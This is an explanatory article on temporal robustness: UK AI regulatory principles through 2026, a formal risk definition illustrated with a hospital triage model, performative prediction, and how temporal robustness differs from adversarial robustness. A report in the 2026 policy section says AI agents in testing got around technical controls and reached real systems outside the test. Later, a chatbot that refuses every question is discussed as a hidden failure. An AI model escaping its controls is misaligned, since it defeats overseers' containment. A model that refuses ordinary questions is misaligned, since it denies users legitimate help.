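# Temporal robustness of AI systems: staying safe as inputs and conditions change

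## What the UK White Paper asks of AI systems over time

Temporal robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep performing safely as its inputs, its surroundings and the system itself change. A system can pass every test at release and be unsafe two years later, even if nobody has attacked it. The people it serves or the right answers may have changed, or its maker may have updated part of it.

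In March 2023, the UK government set out its proposals for regulating AI in a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It gives existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, five principles to apply to AI in their own fields. One of them, on safety, security and robustness, covers a system's whole life but sets no measure or test.

### The basic terms, for a hospital triage model

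The White Paper includes automated healthcare triage among its examples, and a simple version is enough to explain the vocabulary. A nurse in an emergency department enters a patient's age, pulse, temperature, oxygen level and main complaint. A computer returns an urgency score, which helps staff decide who sees a doctor first.

The model is the part of the AI system that turns the nurse's entries into a score. It is a mathematical formula with many adjustable values, and training sets those values. During training, a computer runs the formula over the records of past patients, compares each score with what later happened to the patient, and adjusts the values to reduce the error. If the records run from 2019 to 2022, the model reflects the patients and medicine of those years. The AI system also includes the nurse's screen, the link to the hospital's records and the threshold above which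 a score sets off an alarm. Deployment is the use of the system on real patients after development.

A distribution describes how often each kind of input and correct answer occurs in a given period. Suppose a model misses 2% of urgent cases among patients under 75 and 10% among older patients. If one urgent patient in ten is in the older group, the model misses 2.8% of urgent cases overall. If several care homes open nearby and that share rises to four in ten, the distribution has changed, and the same model misses 5.2%. The correct answer for the same input can also change. For example, a new infection can make a fever and mild cough urgent when they were previously routine.

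The life cycle is everything that happens to the system from the first idea until the hospital switches it off. The UK government's definition includes design, research, training, sale, maintenance and governance as well as daily use. Its account of AI covers both systems trained once and systems that keep learning. A triage model that keeps learning could change from one month to the next without anyone deciding to release a new version.

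### What the principle demands

Under the principle, a system should work robustly, securely and safely "throughout the AI life cycle", and its risks should be "continually identified, assessed and managed". The first requirement applies to the system, which should stay safe, and the second to the people responsible for it, who should keep looking for danger. A hospital can meet either requirement without the other. Its triage model might stay accurate for five years by luck while nobody checks it, or staff might review the model every month but be unable to stop it getting worse because the supplier has no fix.

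The UK government expected regulators to turn the principle into firmer requirements, which might oblige the organisations involved in a system to test it regularly or to carry out due diligence on its functioning, resilience and security. Annex A, which lists factors for regulators to consider, adds that models should be reviewed regularly.

The White Paper sets no interval for "regularly", and neither passage specifies which data a repeated test should use. The second omission is more serious. If the triage model has not changed, rerunning it on test records from 2022 will give the same result as in 2022, however much the hospital's patients have changed. A hospital could do this every month and truthfully call it regular testing, but learn nothing about how the model performs on its current patients.

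"Temporal robustness" refers to the White Paper's demand that a system stay safe over time. The phrase does not appear in the principle's text, Annex A or the footnotes, and the White Paper's list of terms includes the AI life cycle but not robustness. A testable definition would have to specify a measure, a limit and a period, all of which the principle leaves open.

Part of the difficulty is that the principle covers so much. In a 2022 AI policy paper, the government had kept safety separate from security and robustness. It merged them in the White Paper because, in its view, the concepts overlap significantly. Their effects do overlap. If the triage model misses a patient with sepsis, the harm is the same whether an intruder altered the records or the hospital's mix of patients slowly changed. But the tests are different, and a system that withstands deliberate attack can still fail through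 ordinary change. The government was fairly specific about security. It told developers to know the threats at each stage of the life cycle, and it pointed regulators to the machine-learning principles of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). About unintended change, it offered only the general expectation that systems should function reliably as intended and described.

The White Paper's five principles build on the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. OECD Principle 1.4 asks that AI systems be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, and the White Paper repeats the three adjectives in the same order. The OECD principle also lists the conditions under which a system should keep working: normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. This list begins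 to specify which changes a system must withstand, but the White Paper's definition omits it. Neither text specifies how far a system's performance may decline before the system counts as having failed.

There is a decent case for leaving out numerical limits. The government chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology, because a chatbot sorting customer requests for an online clothes shop needs different treatment from a similar one used in medical diagnosis. A single limit on lost accuracy would be too strict for the shop or unsafe for the hospital, and a medical regulator is better placed than a central department to set one for medicine. This approach works only if regulators have the skill and authority to make these decisions. The government acknowledged that many had gaps in technical expertise on AI, and that some worried they lacked a statutory basis for considering the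 principles.

### What the 2024 guidance left open

In February 2024 the UK government followed up with *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), voluntary guidance that lets each regulator decide how to treat the principles. It repeats the sentence about the life cycle word for word, but a regulator that wants to communicate the level of risk in its field will have to define safety, security and robustness itself. The first "key question" under the principle is how the regulator describes these things in its remit.

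The guidance is a little more concrete than the White Paper about reassessing risk over time, suggesting that regulators could stipulate regular risk assessments, with safeguards updated to match. It is softer on testing, because the government wrote in 2023 that regulators might require regular tests but asked in 2024 how they would encourage them. The government also wanted test results to be shared along the supply chain, so that a hospital buying a triage system could see what its developer had found.

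Whether a triage model keeps working well over time depends largely on the developer's choice of training records and plan for updates. But a regulator can hold a developer to account only if the developer falls within its remit, and the UK government accepted that some sector regulators might be able to place legal responsibility only on the organisation that deploys a system. Although the principle covers the whole life cycle, those regulators could in practice apply it only to the later part.

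Technical standards might have supplied the missing tests, and the government hoped that regulators would use them as benchmarks. Annex A names ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on assessing the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. It covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof in place of trial runs. For the triage model, such a proof might show that changing a patient's pulse by two beats or less, with everything else held fixed, cannot move the patient from "urgent" to "routine". This is a strong result about small changes to an input, but it holds only for one fixed model and one stated range of inputs, and it does not show whether "urgent" is still the right answer in 2026. An engineer could usefully repeat the proof over the model's life cycle, for each new version or range of inputs, but this would still not test performance on later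 patients.

The 2024 guidance does not suggest ISO/IEC 24029-2. For this principle it lists four other documents, which cover risk management, the ability to intervene in an automated system, functional safety and the testing of AI-based systems. The last is the closest to what a hospital would need. The UK government described it as introducing ways to test models and identifying the difficulties of doing so. The government did not describe any of the four as setting a level of performance that a system must maintain over time, and it said that mentioning a standard did not amount to endorsing it.

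### The legal position at the end of 2026

The White Paper's principles began without legal force. The government planned to introduce a legal duty, when parliamentary time allowed, for regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, meaning they would have to show that they had taken them into account. It reserved the right to drop the plan if monitoring showed the duty was unnecessary. The duty would have been light, because a regulator could have considered the robustness principle, decided that its sector needed no action, and still complied. It would not have applied directly to hospitals or AI companies.

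The duty appears never to have become law. In September 2026, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the UK as still without a comprehensive legal framework for AI, and the AI bill many had expected from the Labour government had not appeared. A minister answering a question on AI legislation in the House of Lords that July offered a "regulation for growth Bill", according to the proceedings reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

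The Conservative government had promised a second, more detailed phase of the guidance by summer 2024 and a third on joint work between regulators. It lost office in July 2024, and it is uncertain whether either phase ever appeared. The department responsible has since been abolished under the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, as Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported.

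On 7 September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, gave Parliament a written statement on recent AI incidents, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He mentioned neither the five principles nor any duty on regulators to consider them. The only bill he named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations in critical services, including health, to identify, manage and mitigate evolving cyber threats. This wording is close to the White Paper's on continual risk management, but it covers only cyber risk. As Narayan described it, the bill would require a hospital within its scope to keep watching for intruders in its triage system, but not to check that the system's scores were still right.

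The statement does address change over time, in a way that the triage example does not capture. Narayan cited tests by the AI Security Institute, the government's own evaluation body, in which the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He concluded that the standard of security and oversight needed to contain such models would have to advance as well. The acceptable rate of missed emergencies for a triage model can stay the same for years, but a safeguard that was adequate for leading models last winter may be inadequate now because the models have become more capable.

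The incidents involved AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Their operators had left them to work for hours or days, and some of the agents got around technical controls and reached real computer systems outside the test. According to Narayan, all of this happened in testing or development environments. That fits poorly with the government's general policy. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from February, Narayan (2026) had said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, but these agents did their damage before reaching that point. The White Paper's definition of the life cycle covers them because it includes research, training and development, but the definition has no legal force.

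During the autumn, policy moved mostly towards controlling the most advanced models. In October the government tabled a new clause for the cyber bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Such a power would allow repeated testing but not require it. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary". By 2 December, however, the government was putting international agreement first, with Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies as the occasion, and leaving dedicated domestic legislation until afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

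### Regulators and the principle

Because there is no new statute, any force the principle has comes from rules that regulators already enforce. In an annex to its 2024 guidance, the UK government matched existing publications to the principles and placed two under safety, security and robustness. Guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) on software and AI as a medical device explains how existing law protects patients and what it requires of businesses. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, covers, among other topics, how AI can worsen known security risks.

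Both are real constraints on a triage system, and the MHRA's matters more for patients. It is doubtful that either applies the principle, because the annex lists existing guidance that the government sorted under new headings. The MHRA had published its roadmap for AI in medical devices in 2022, the year before the White Paper. The annex's summaries of the two documents do not mention performance that declines over time, though medical device law separately requires monitoring of products after release.

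More recent work by regulators also tends to focus on security. In an October 2026 briefing, the law firm TLT (2026) reported that a Financial Conduct Authority review had found advanced AI was uncovering software vulnerabilities faster than many financial firms could respond. A bank's defences can therefore weaken even if the bank changes nothing, which is the kind of problem the principle describes. However, the review covered cyber resilience, not the accuracy of the firms' own models.

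The same briefing covers a new government toolkit that is more relevant to the triage case. It is for public sector bodies that design, buy or deploy AI, and it sorts risks across a project's life cycle into nine categories, including technical robustness. A public hospital could use it to decide when to re-examine its model and what to look for. TLT saw the toolkit as another sign that British policymakers prefer practical tools to AI-specific regulation.

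## A working definition of temporal robustness

ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international standard from 2022, describes robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) cites that wording and uses the term in much the same way, for performance that holds up when a system's task or environment changes. A hospital could not test its triage model against either definition, because neither specifies the level of performance, the circumstances or the length of time. The working definition below adds all three, but it has no official standing.

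### Building the definition

Let t be the number of months since the hospital began using the model. Pₜ is the distribution of patients' readings and correct answers in month t. fₜ is the system as it stands in that month, including any updates. A loss is a number for how bad one output is for one patient, such as 1 for a missed emergency and 0 for anything else. The risk, Rₜ, is the average loss in that month:

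Rₜ = E[loss of fₜ on a case from Pₜ]

E stands for "expected value", an average that weights each case by how often it occurs. The system is temporally robust if

Rₜ ≤ τ for every t from 0 to T, on every path in C.

Here τ is the highest acceptable risk and T is the horizon, the last month the claim covers. A path is one way the data and the system might develop, month by month, and C is a named class of such paths. The average may cover only some patients. For triage, an obvious measure is the share of urgent patients the model misses, which is an average over urgent patients alone.

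Suppose the hospital sets τ at 4% and T at 24 months. The model from the previous section misses 2% of urgent cases among patients under 75 and 10% among older patients. If older patients make up a fraction s of the urgent cases, the model misses 2 + 8s per cent overall, which reaches 4% when s is 25%. The model is therefore temporally robust for the class of paths on which s stays at or below 25% and nothing else changes. It is not robust for a class that also includes the 40% share from the care-home example.

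Without a named class of paths, the definition would cover every possible path, and no system would meet it. On some path, the model gets every arriving patient wrong, so its risk is 100%. Even a model with no errors today would fail, because on some path the correct answers reverse overnight. The hospital has to choose a class that includes the changes it can reasonably expect, which requires knowing its patients and its neighbourhood as well as the model.

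The other parts of the definition also rule out specific mistakes. If the hospital reruns its 2022 test every month, it measures fₜ on P₀, the 2022 patients, rather than on current patients. The limit has to hold every month because a yearly average can hide a bad month. A model that misses 12% of urgent patients in January and 1% in each later month averages under 2% for the year. The definition sets a horizon because no evidence could support a claim about all future time.

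Jensen and colleagues point out that robustness is a matter of degree. The definition gives a yes or no, but the hospital can turn it into a scale by holding τ and T fixed and finding the largest change the model tolerates, which in the example is a 25% share of older patients. They also note that a change can make the task harder, so that even an ideal system would do worse. If older patients have vaguer symptoms, perhaps no model could stay under 4%. The definition still counts this as a failure. The developer may not be to blame, but the hospital should use this result to decide whether to keep using the model, since patients face the risk either way.

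### Where the change comes from

To specify a class of paths, the hospital has to say what may change. Three kinds of change affect the data. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not, as when new care homes send more older patients. In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but the patients within each category, urgent or routine, look like those of the past. A winter with twice the usual number of heart attacks is roughly a label shift. In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, as with the new infection in the earlier example.

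These categories are clearly separate only when the inputs determine the answer, and often they don't. For example, some patients with a certain pulse and temperature are urgent and others are not. When emergencies become rarer, the chance that a patient with those readings is urgent falls too. The label shift then changes the best guess for the same input, which looks like concept shift but has a different cause. An engineer who knows the cause can sometimes repair the model by adjusting its alarm threshold instead of retraining it.

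Usage varies between fields. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* uses "model drift" for the decline in performance that follows a change in the data. Its example is a fraud detector that worked before the pandemic and failed once people shopped differently. Some machine-learning researchers use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution over time, which would include all three kinds of shift above.

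The system can change as well. A supplier may release a new version or replace a component that the hospital has never heard of. Some systems also change themselves. Jensen and colleagues distinguish a self-driving car that slows down on a snow-covered road from one that learns from experience how wind-blown dust affects its braking. The first car responds to road conditions using the same rules throughout, while the second has a different fₜ each time it learns, so testers cannot assume that earlier results still apply.

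Changes in users and settings are easier to overlook. Nurses may start typing shorter descriptions of the main complaint, or stop responding to alarms. The hospital may buy thermometers that read slightly high. It may also start sending patients home based on the score, without a nurse's check. The model then makes the same errors but each one does more harm, so the loss has changed even though the data and the model have not. If the measure is harm to patients, fₜ has to cover everything between the patient's arrival and the decision, including the staff.

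### When a model changes its own data

A model's outputs can also change the data that arrive later. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed data distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a map, D(θ), where θ is the model's adjustable values and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results once people make decisions with that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on D(θ).

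Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which someone predicts a yes-or-no outcome from one feature, X, which is either +1 or −1. The true chance of "yes" is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's own effect and ε is how strongly the model's predictions feed back into the outcome. The model predicts a chance of ½ + θX. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model trained on data from before anyone used it has θ = 0.2. Using the model strengthens the pattern, so retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and the values settle at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. Retraining then returns the same model, a condition they call performative stability. But the model with the lowest performative risk has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

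The difference between those two models matters for safety. If "yes" means default and X = +1 marks a risky applicant, then 70% of risky applicants would default with no feedback, 75% under the stable model, and nearly 77% under the lowest-risk model. Defaults among the other applicants fall by the same amount. The lowest-risk model has a lower average squared error than the stable model (0.183 against 0.188), partly because it pushes people towards the outcomes it predicts. A bank that set τ for prediction error alone would prefer it.

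Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the loss function is smooth and curves steeply enough around a single minimum, and if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. They also assume that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) relaxes this assumption by letting the data depend on the population's current state as well as on the model. This version can describe groups that find out about a new model, or gather the means to respond to it, at different speeds.

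Neither version accounts for outside changes such as a pandemic. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) adds them by treating the data at each time as a mixture, in which one part responds to the deployed model and the rest changes independently of it. (Pₜ here means the whole mixture, but in the paper it means only the outside part.) As long as the feedback is not too strong, each retraining brings the model closer to the one that would be stable under current conditions. But that stable model keeps moving, and the further it moves in total, the weaker the paper's guarantee becomes. Retraining on recent data therefore works well when outside conditions change slowly, but can fail when they change sharply and often.

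Even a strong guarantee of this kind would not make a system temporally robust. Lee and Zrnic limit the sum of the extra loss over the whole period, so the guarantee can hold even if one month is very bad. They also measure the extra loss against the stable model, whose own risk might be above τ.

### The same model with fewer emergencies

Label shift can greatly change how a model performs on the ward even if the model stays the same. Suppose the triage model catches 90% of urgent patients (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 95% of the others (its specificity). At first, 10% of patients are urgent. Then a nearby walk-in clinic closes, people with minor complaints come to the emergency department instead, and the urgent share, or prevalence, falls to 2%. Assume the newcomers resemble the non-urgent patients the department already saw, so sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

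| Per 1,000 patients | 10% urgent | 2% urgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent patients | 100 | 20 |
| Urgent patients caught | 90 | 18 |
| Urgent patients missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 66.7% | 26.9% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 94.5% | 94.9% |

The share of the model's alarms that are right has fallen from two in three to about one in four. Whether the model is temporally robust depends on the measure. It misses 10% of urgent patients in both periods, so its result against a limit on that share doesn't change. If at least half of all alarms must be right, the model passes in the first period and fails in the second. The hospital might want both rules, because nurses may stop hurrying to alarms when about three in four are false, and then urgent patients wait even though the model has flagged them.

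Overall accuracy, the last row of the table, rises slightly, so a hospital that watched only this figure would conclude that nothing was wrong. In the second period, a computer that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate while missing all 20 urgent patients.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the errors get worse. In the first period, the model makes 55 errors per 1,000 patients, 10 of them missed emergencies and 45 false alarms. If an update changed this to 30 missed emergencies and 25 false alarms, accuracy would still be 94.5%, but the model would miss three times as many emergencies. Accuracy counts a missed case of sepsis and a false alarm equally, so a loss meant to measure safety has to weight them differently.

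### Hard cases

A model that missed 15% of urgent patients every month for five years would have maintained its level of performance, so it would look robust under the ISO wording. With τ at 4%, it would fail in the first month. This is why the definition uses a fixed limit rather than the change since release. The limit still has to be sensible, because a hospital that set τ at 20% would pass the same model.

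A system can also keep its measured risk low by being useless. A triage model that marks every patient as urgent misses no emergencies, and a medical chatbot that refuses every question gives no dangerous advice. If the loss counts only missed emergencies or dangerous answers, both systems will always have zero risk. But the triage model is unsafe in practice, because the sickest patients wait in the same queue as everyone else. The definition therefore needs a second measure with its own limit, such as the share of non-urgent patients flagged as urgent or of reasonable questions refused, and the system has to meet both limits in the same month. Without the second limit, an update that doubled the chatbot's refusals could be mistaken for a safety improvement.

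A model's overall miss rate can also stay the same while the model gets worse for one group. Suppose a fifth of urgent patients are 75 or older. If the model misses 2% of younger patients and 10% of older ones, it misses 3.6% overall. An update then lowers the younger group's rate to 1% and raises the older group's to 14%. The overall rate is still 3.6%, within the limit of 4%, although the model now misses one older patient in seven. To catch this, the hospital has to set a limit for each group it cares about. With a 4% limit for each group, this model would have failed even before the update. However, a small group may have too few urgent patients each month for a reliable rate, and no list of groups is complete.

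In the last case, the model is still accurate by the old standard, but the standard has changed. Suppose doctors begin to treat a mildly low oxygen level as urgent. The model agrees with the 2022 standard as often as before, so a test labeled with the 2022 answers will show no decline. But Pₜ contains the answers that are correct at time t, so the model's true risk has risen. To measure that risk, someone has to relabel recent cases using the new standard. If the doctors disagree about the new standard, Rₜ has no single value until they settle it.

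The limit, τ, can also go out of date. Narayan argues that safeguards for leading models must improve as the models become more capable, which implies a lower τ next year than this year. An organisation that lowers τ should state a new claim with the new limit, because evidence that a system met the old limit does not show that it meets a stricter one.

### Reliability and resilience

Engineers usually call a system reliable if it does what they require without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. If the triage model always returned a score within a second, and the same score for the same entries, it would be reliable in that sense, but it could still be temporally unsafe if the patients changed. Resilience is the ability to recover. If the model breaches its limit in March and the hospital has it back under the limit by April, the system is resilient, but it was not temporally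 robust over that period. A quick recovery is good enough for some uses, but in an emergency department it may not help the patients the model missed in March.

Some researchers use these terms differently. Jensen and colleagues associate "resilience" with deliberate attacks, which they exclude from their account of robustness. Higham, introducing a 2026 theme issue of *Philosophical Transactions A*, includes reliability in his definition of safety, under which an AI system should fulfil its functional requirements so as to operate reliably. He defines robustness as the ability to adapt to natural or unexpected changes in the training data or the setting where people use the system. The working definition combines these two ideas, using the limit τ to express safety and the class C to specify the changes.

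### Other technical meanings of the phrase

A search for "temporal robustness" mostly turns up research on other subjects. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for how well large language models (LLMs) handle dates in questions. Mistral-7B, a small language model, correctly named Nawaz Sharif as Pakistan's prime minister in 1992, but gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010.

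Wallat and colleagues put six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, through eight tests. Five of the tests alter a question: they replace the year with a phrase such as "five years ago", remove it, move it to the front, change it to a wrong year, or reverse the question so that it asks for the date. In the other three, the model judges a dated claim, dates an event, or decides which of two events came first. When a relative phrase replaced the year, the models lost 28% to 50% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the question asked for the date instead, they lost 47% to 68%. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77% of events and the exact day for 56%. Some of the losses are not faults. A question without a year may have several correct answers, and the researchers expected scores to fall.

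Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, set a stricter test called TimeStress. It covers 2,003 facts that were true for a known period, such as Barack Obama's presidency. For each fact, they compared the probability that a model gave to the answer "Barack Obama" after a question about 2011 with the probability after the same question about 1998. Of the 18 models, the best five favoured the correct date in 72% to 83% of comparisons. A model counted as robust on a fact only if it favoured the correct date in every comparison, and the best model managed this for 6% of the facts. Favouring one of dozens of wrong dates was enough to fail, so the 6% partly reflects the strict scoring. But even on facts where a model favoured the correct date in at least 95% of comparisons, 9% of the wrong dates it favoured were separated from the true period by at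 least three times that period's length.

All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The studies also test a different property from the one defined here. A model could pass all eight tests on the day of its release and become unsafe a year later, and a triage model may never process a date. The two meanings overlap in questions such as "Who was prime minister five years ago?" The correct answer depends on the day someone asks, so for a language model the question undergoes concept shift simply because time passes.

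In control engineering, temporal robustness is how far the timing of events can shift before a system breaks a rule. *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose blood pressure staff must measure between 10 and 20 minutes after an injection. A reading at 11 minutes obeys the rule with 1 minute to spare, while a reading at 15 minutes could come up to 5 minutes earlier or later and still obey it.

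The calculation becomes harder when several signals can shift in time separately. Lindemann, Rodionova and Pappas (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals*, describe three cars that must pass through a blind junction in an agreed order. If all three are late by the same amount, they keep that order, but if only one is late, two of them may be in the junction at once. In a numerical example, two oscillating signals must stay close together during a set interval. They do so under a shared shift of up to 12 time steps, but under separate shifts of only up to 3. The margin for separate shifts can never be larger than the margin for shared ones, because a shared shift is just a set of equal separate shifts. It also takes far more work to compute, since checking every shift of up to 10 steps in either direction takes at most 21 trials when three signals shift together and 9,261 when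 they shift separately.

In *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues credit Donzé and Maler (2010) with the first attempt to define temporal robustness. They say that definition resembles the version with separate shifts, whereas Silvetti and colleagues describe it as one uniform shift of the whole record.

A timing margin, like the 25% figure for the triage model, is the largest change a system can take before it breaks a rule. The margin describes delays of seconds or minutes in one stretch of behaviour, and the working definition covers months or years, but an engineer could use them together. If the cars at the junction need a margin of at least 2 seconds, the engineer would use the margin as the safety measure and ask whether it stays at 2 seconds or more in every month up to T as the brakes wear and the traffic changes.

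## How temporal robustness differs from adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep performing when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. Much of the research on it concerns image classifiers, which name the object in a photograph and can get it wrong after a change too slight for a person to notice. A hospital might similarly worry that someone could tamper with the readings that reach its triage model, and a supplier might offer a test against tampering as proof that the model is "robust". The hospital would learn little from that test about how well the model will perform on next year's patients.

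### The adversarial formula

Researchers usually measure adversarial robustness by the adversarial risk:

E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)]

Here x is an input, y is its correct answer and f is the model. An opponent changes the input by δ, and the size of that change, ‖δ‖, can be at most ε. The formula takes the largest loss an allowed change can cause for each input, then averages these losses over all inputs. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) uses this form with squared error as the loss.

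The size of a change can be measured in several ways. One common measure is the largest change to any single feature (one of the numbers in the input, such as a patient's pulse). Another is the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs. A proof that changing the pulse by up to two beats per minute cannot turn "urgent" into "routine" guarantees adversarial robustness with ε set to two beats per minute.

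| | Adversarial risk | Temporal definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who or what chooses the change | An opponent who wants the model to fail | Usually nobody, since patients, suppliers and habits change for their own reasons |
| How large it may be | At most ε for each input | Whatever the class C includes, such as new proportions of patients or new correct answers |
| Worst or typical case | The worst change for each input, averaged over inputs | The average over each month's cases, which must stay within τ even in the worst month on the worst path |
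| Time | Does not appear | Every month from 0 to T |

Both definitions combine an average with a maximum, but in opposite orders. Adversarial robustness is enough for temporal robustness in one case, when every path in C moves each input by at most ε and leaves the model and the correct answers unchanged. Ordinary change then cannot do more damage than an adversary who can move inputs by the same amount, so if the adversarial risk is at most τ, the system is temporally robust for C.

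Few real changes fit the adversarial formula this neatly. The new infection in the earlier example changes the correct answer, y, which the formula holds fixed, and the new care homes change the mix of patients without changing any patient's readings, so no value of ε describes either change.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) contains a similar argument about neural networks. Making a network more robust to the worst small change provably makes it more robust to random noise. But researchers often measure the size of attacks in ways that fit natural changes poorly, and in those cases testing a network against attacks can't show how badly natural changes could affect it.

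### Two worked examples

Suppose a model uses a single blood-test score to classify patients as routine or urgent. The two groups are equally common. Routine patients average −2 and urgent patients +2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the model classifies anyone above 0 as urgent. It misclassifies 2.3% of patients.

An opponent who can change each score by up to 0.5 does the most damage by raising every routine patient's score and lowering every urgent patient's score by the full 0.5. With the cut at 0, this increases the error to 6.7%. Now suppose there is no opponent, but the laboratory's machine drifts until it reads 1.5 too high. The average score becomes −0.5 for routine patients and +3.5 for urgent ones. The model misses almost no urgent patients but wrongly flags 31% of routine ones, for an overall error of 15.4%. If the error limit is 10%, the model is adversarially robust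 for ε = 0.5 but not temporally robust for a class of paths that includes this fault.

The fault does more damage partly because it is three times as large as the attack. A fault of 0.5 would raise the error to only 3.7%, less than the attack does, because it pushes routine patients towards the cut but urgent patients away from it. The comparison is still fair because engineers often choose ε to represent what an opponent could change without anyone noticing, and nothing keeps a laboratory machine's fault within that limit.

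The second model adds up 100 independent features. Each averages −0.2 for routine patients and +0.2 for urgent ones, with a standard deviation of 1, so any one feature is nearly useless on its own. The total averages −20 or +20 with a standard deviation of 10, and the error is again 2.3%. An opponent who can move every feature by 0.2, a fifth of its standard deviation, can move the total by 20. Both groups then average 0, and the model is wrong half the time.

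Ordinary change can harm this model much less than an attack. If five features stop carrying information, perhaps because the hospital drops a test and random values replace its results, the averages shrink to −19 and +19 and the error rises only to 2.9%. With the same 10% limit, the model is temporally robust for the class of paths on which up to five features fail, even though it is not adversarially robust for ε = 0.2.

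An attack on the second model works because all 100 small changes push the same way. If each feature moved by 0.2 in a random direction, the changes would mostly cancel out and the error would be 2.5%. But changes can also line up without an attacker. If one faulty instrument raised all 100 features by 0.2 for every patient, the error would be 25%. The hospital therefore has to know which features share a cause, which it can't learn by testing them one at a time.

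The two models also need different repairs. The hospital can correct for the faulty blood-test machine by moving the cutoff from 0 to 1.5, which returns the error rate to 2.3%. Moving the cutoff does not help against the attack on the first model, because 0 is already the best cutoff.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Both examples are artificial, and real models might do better. Training against attacks could teach a model to use sturdier features that also survive ordinary change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) checked whether this had happened by testing 204 models in 213 conditions. All the models classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that was long the standard test for image recognition.

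Taori and colleagues distinguished synthetic changes, made by altering existing photographs, from natural ones, which come from using new, unaltered photographs. The synthetic changes included noise, blur, artificial fog and adversarial attacks. The main natural change was a switch to ImageNetV2, a set of test photographs that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had earlier collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set.

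A simple comparison of scores would mislead, because a model that is better at the original test is usually better at the new one too. The researchers therefore used standard models to predict a model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the old ones. They defined effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the old test, acc₂ is accuracy on the new one and β(acc₁) is the prediction. A model has positive effective robustness only if it beats the prediction.

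Gains against synthetic changes barely predicted gains on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar damage, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural changes, and the benefit was small. At best, it cut the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points. One model trained on about 300 times the usual amount of data did slightly worse than predicted.

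There were exceptions. On two tests that compare neighbouring frames of a video, models trained against attacks scored an average of 6.7 and 4.9 points above the prediction. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ slightly from each other, as attacked images do from the originals. But the training also lowered accuracy in general, and versions of ResNet50, a common network, still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on those tests with the training than without it. On a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, one model trained against attacks scored 22.7 points above the prediction and 5.7 points above its counterpart without that training.

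The 2020 figures come from models that are now old, so they may not apply to current ones. They also compare collections of photographs, or frames seconds apart, rather than one year with the next. Still, they show that a model hardened against attack does not necessarily cope better with ordinary change.

Later work found that adversarial training can do harm. In this method, developers add deliberately altered inputs to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. Moayeri and colleagues studied its effect on spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data but do not determine it. A typical example is the background of a photograph, such as water behind a seabird. Researchers had already found the same weakness in medical models, where pneumonia detectors relied on markers specific to one hospital and did worse at others. Such a marker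 might also disappear within the same hospital if it replaced its scanner.

Moayeri and colleagues showed why adversarial training can increase this reliance, using a model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its adversarial loss can be written as

σ² + 2cεσ‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖²,

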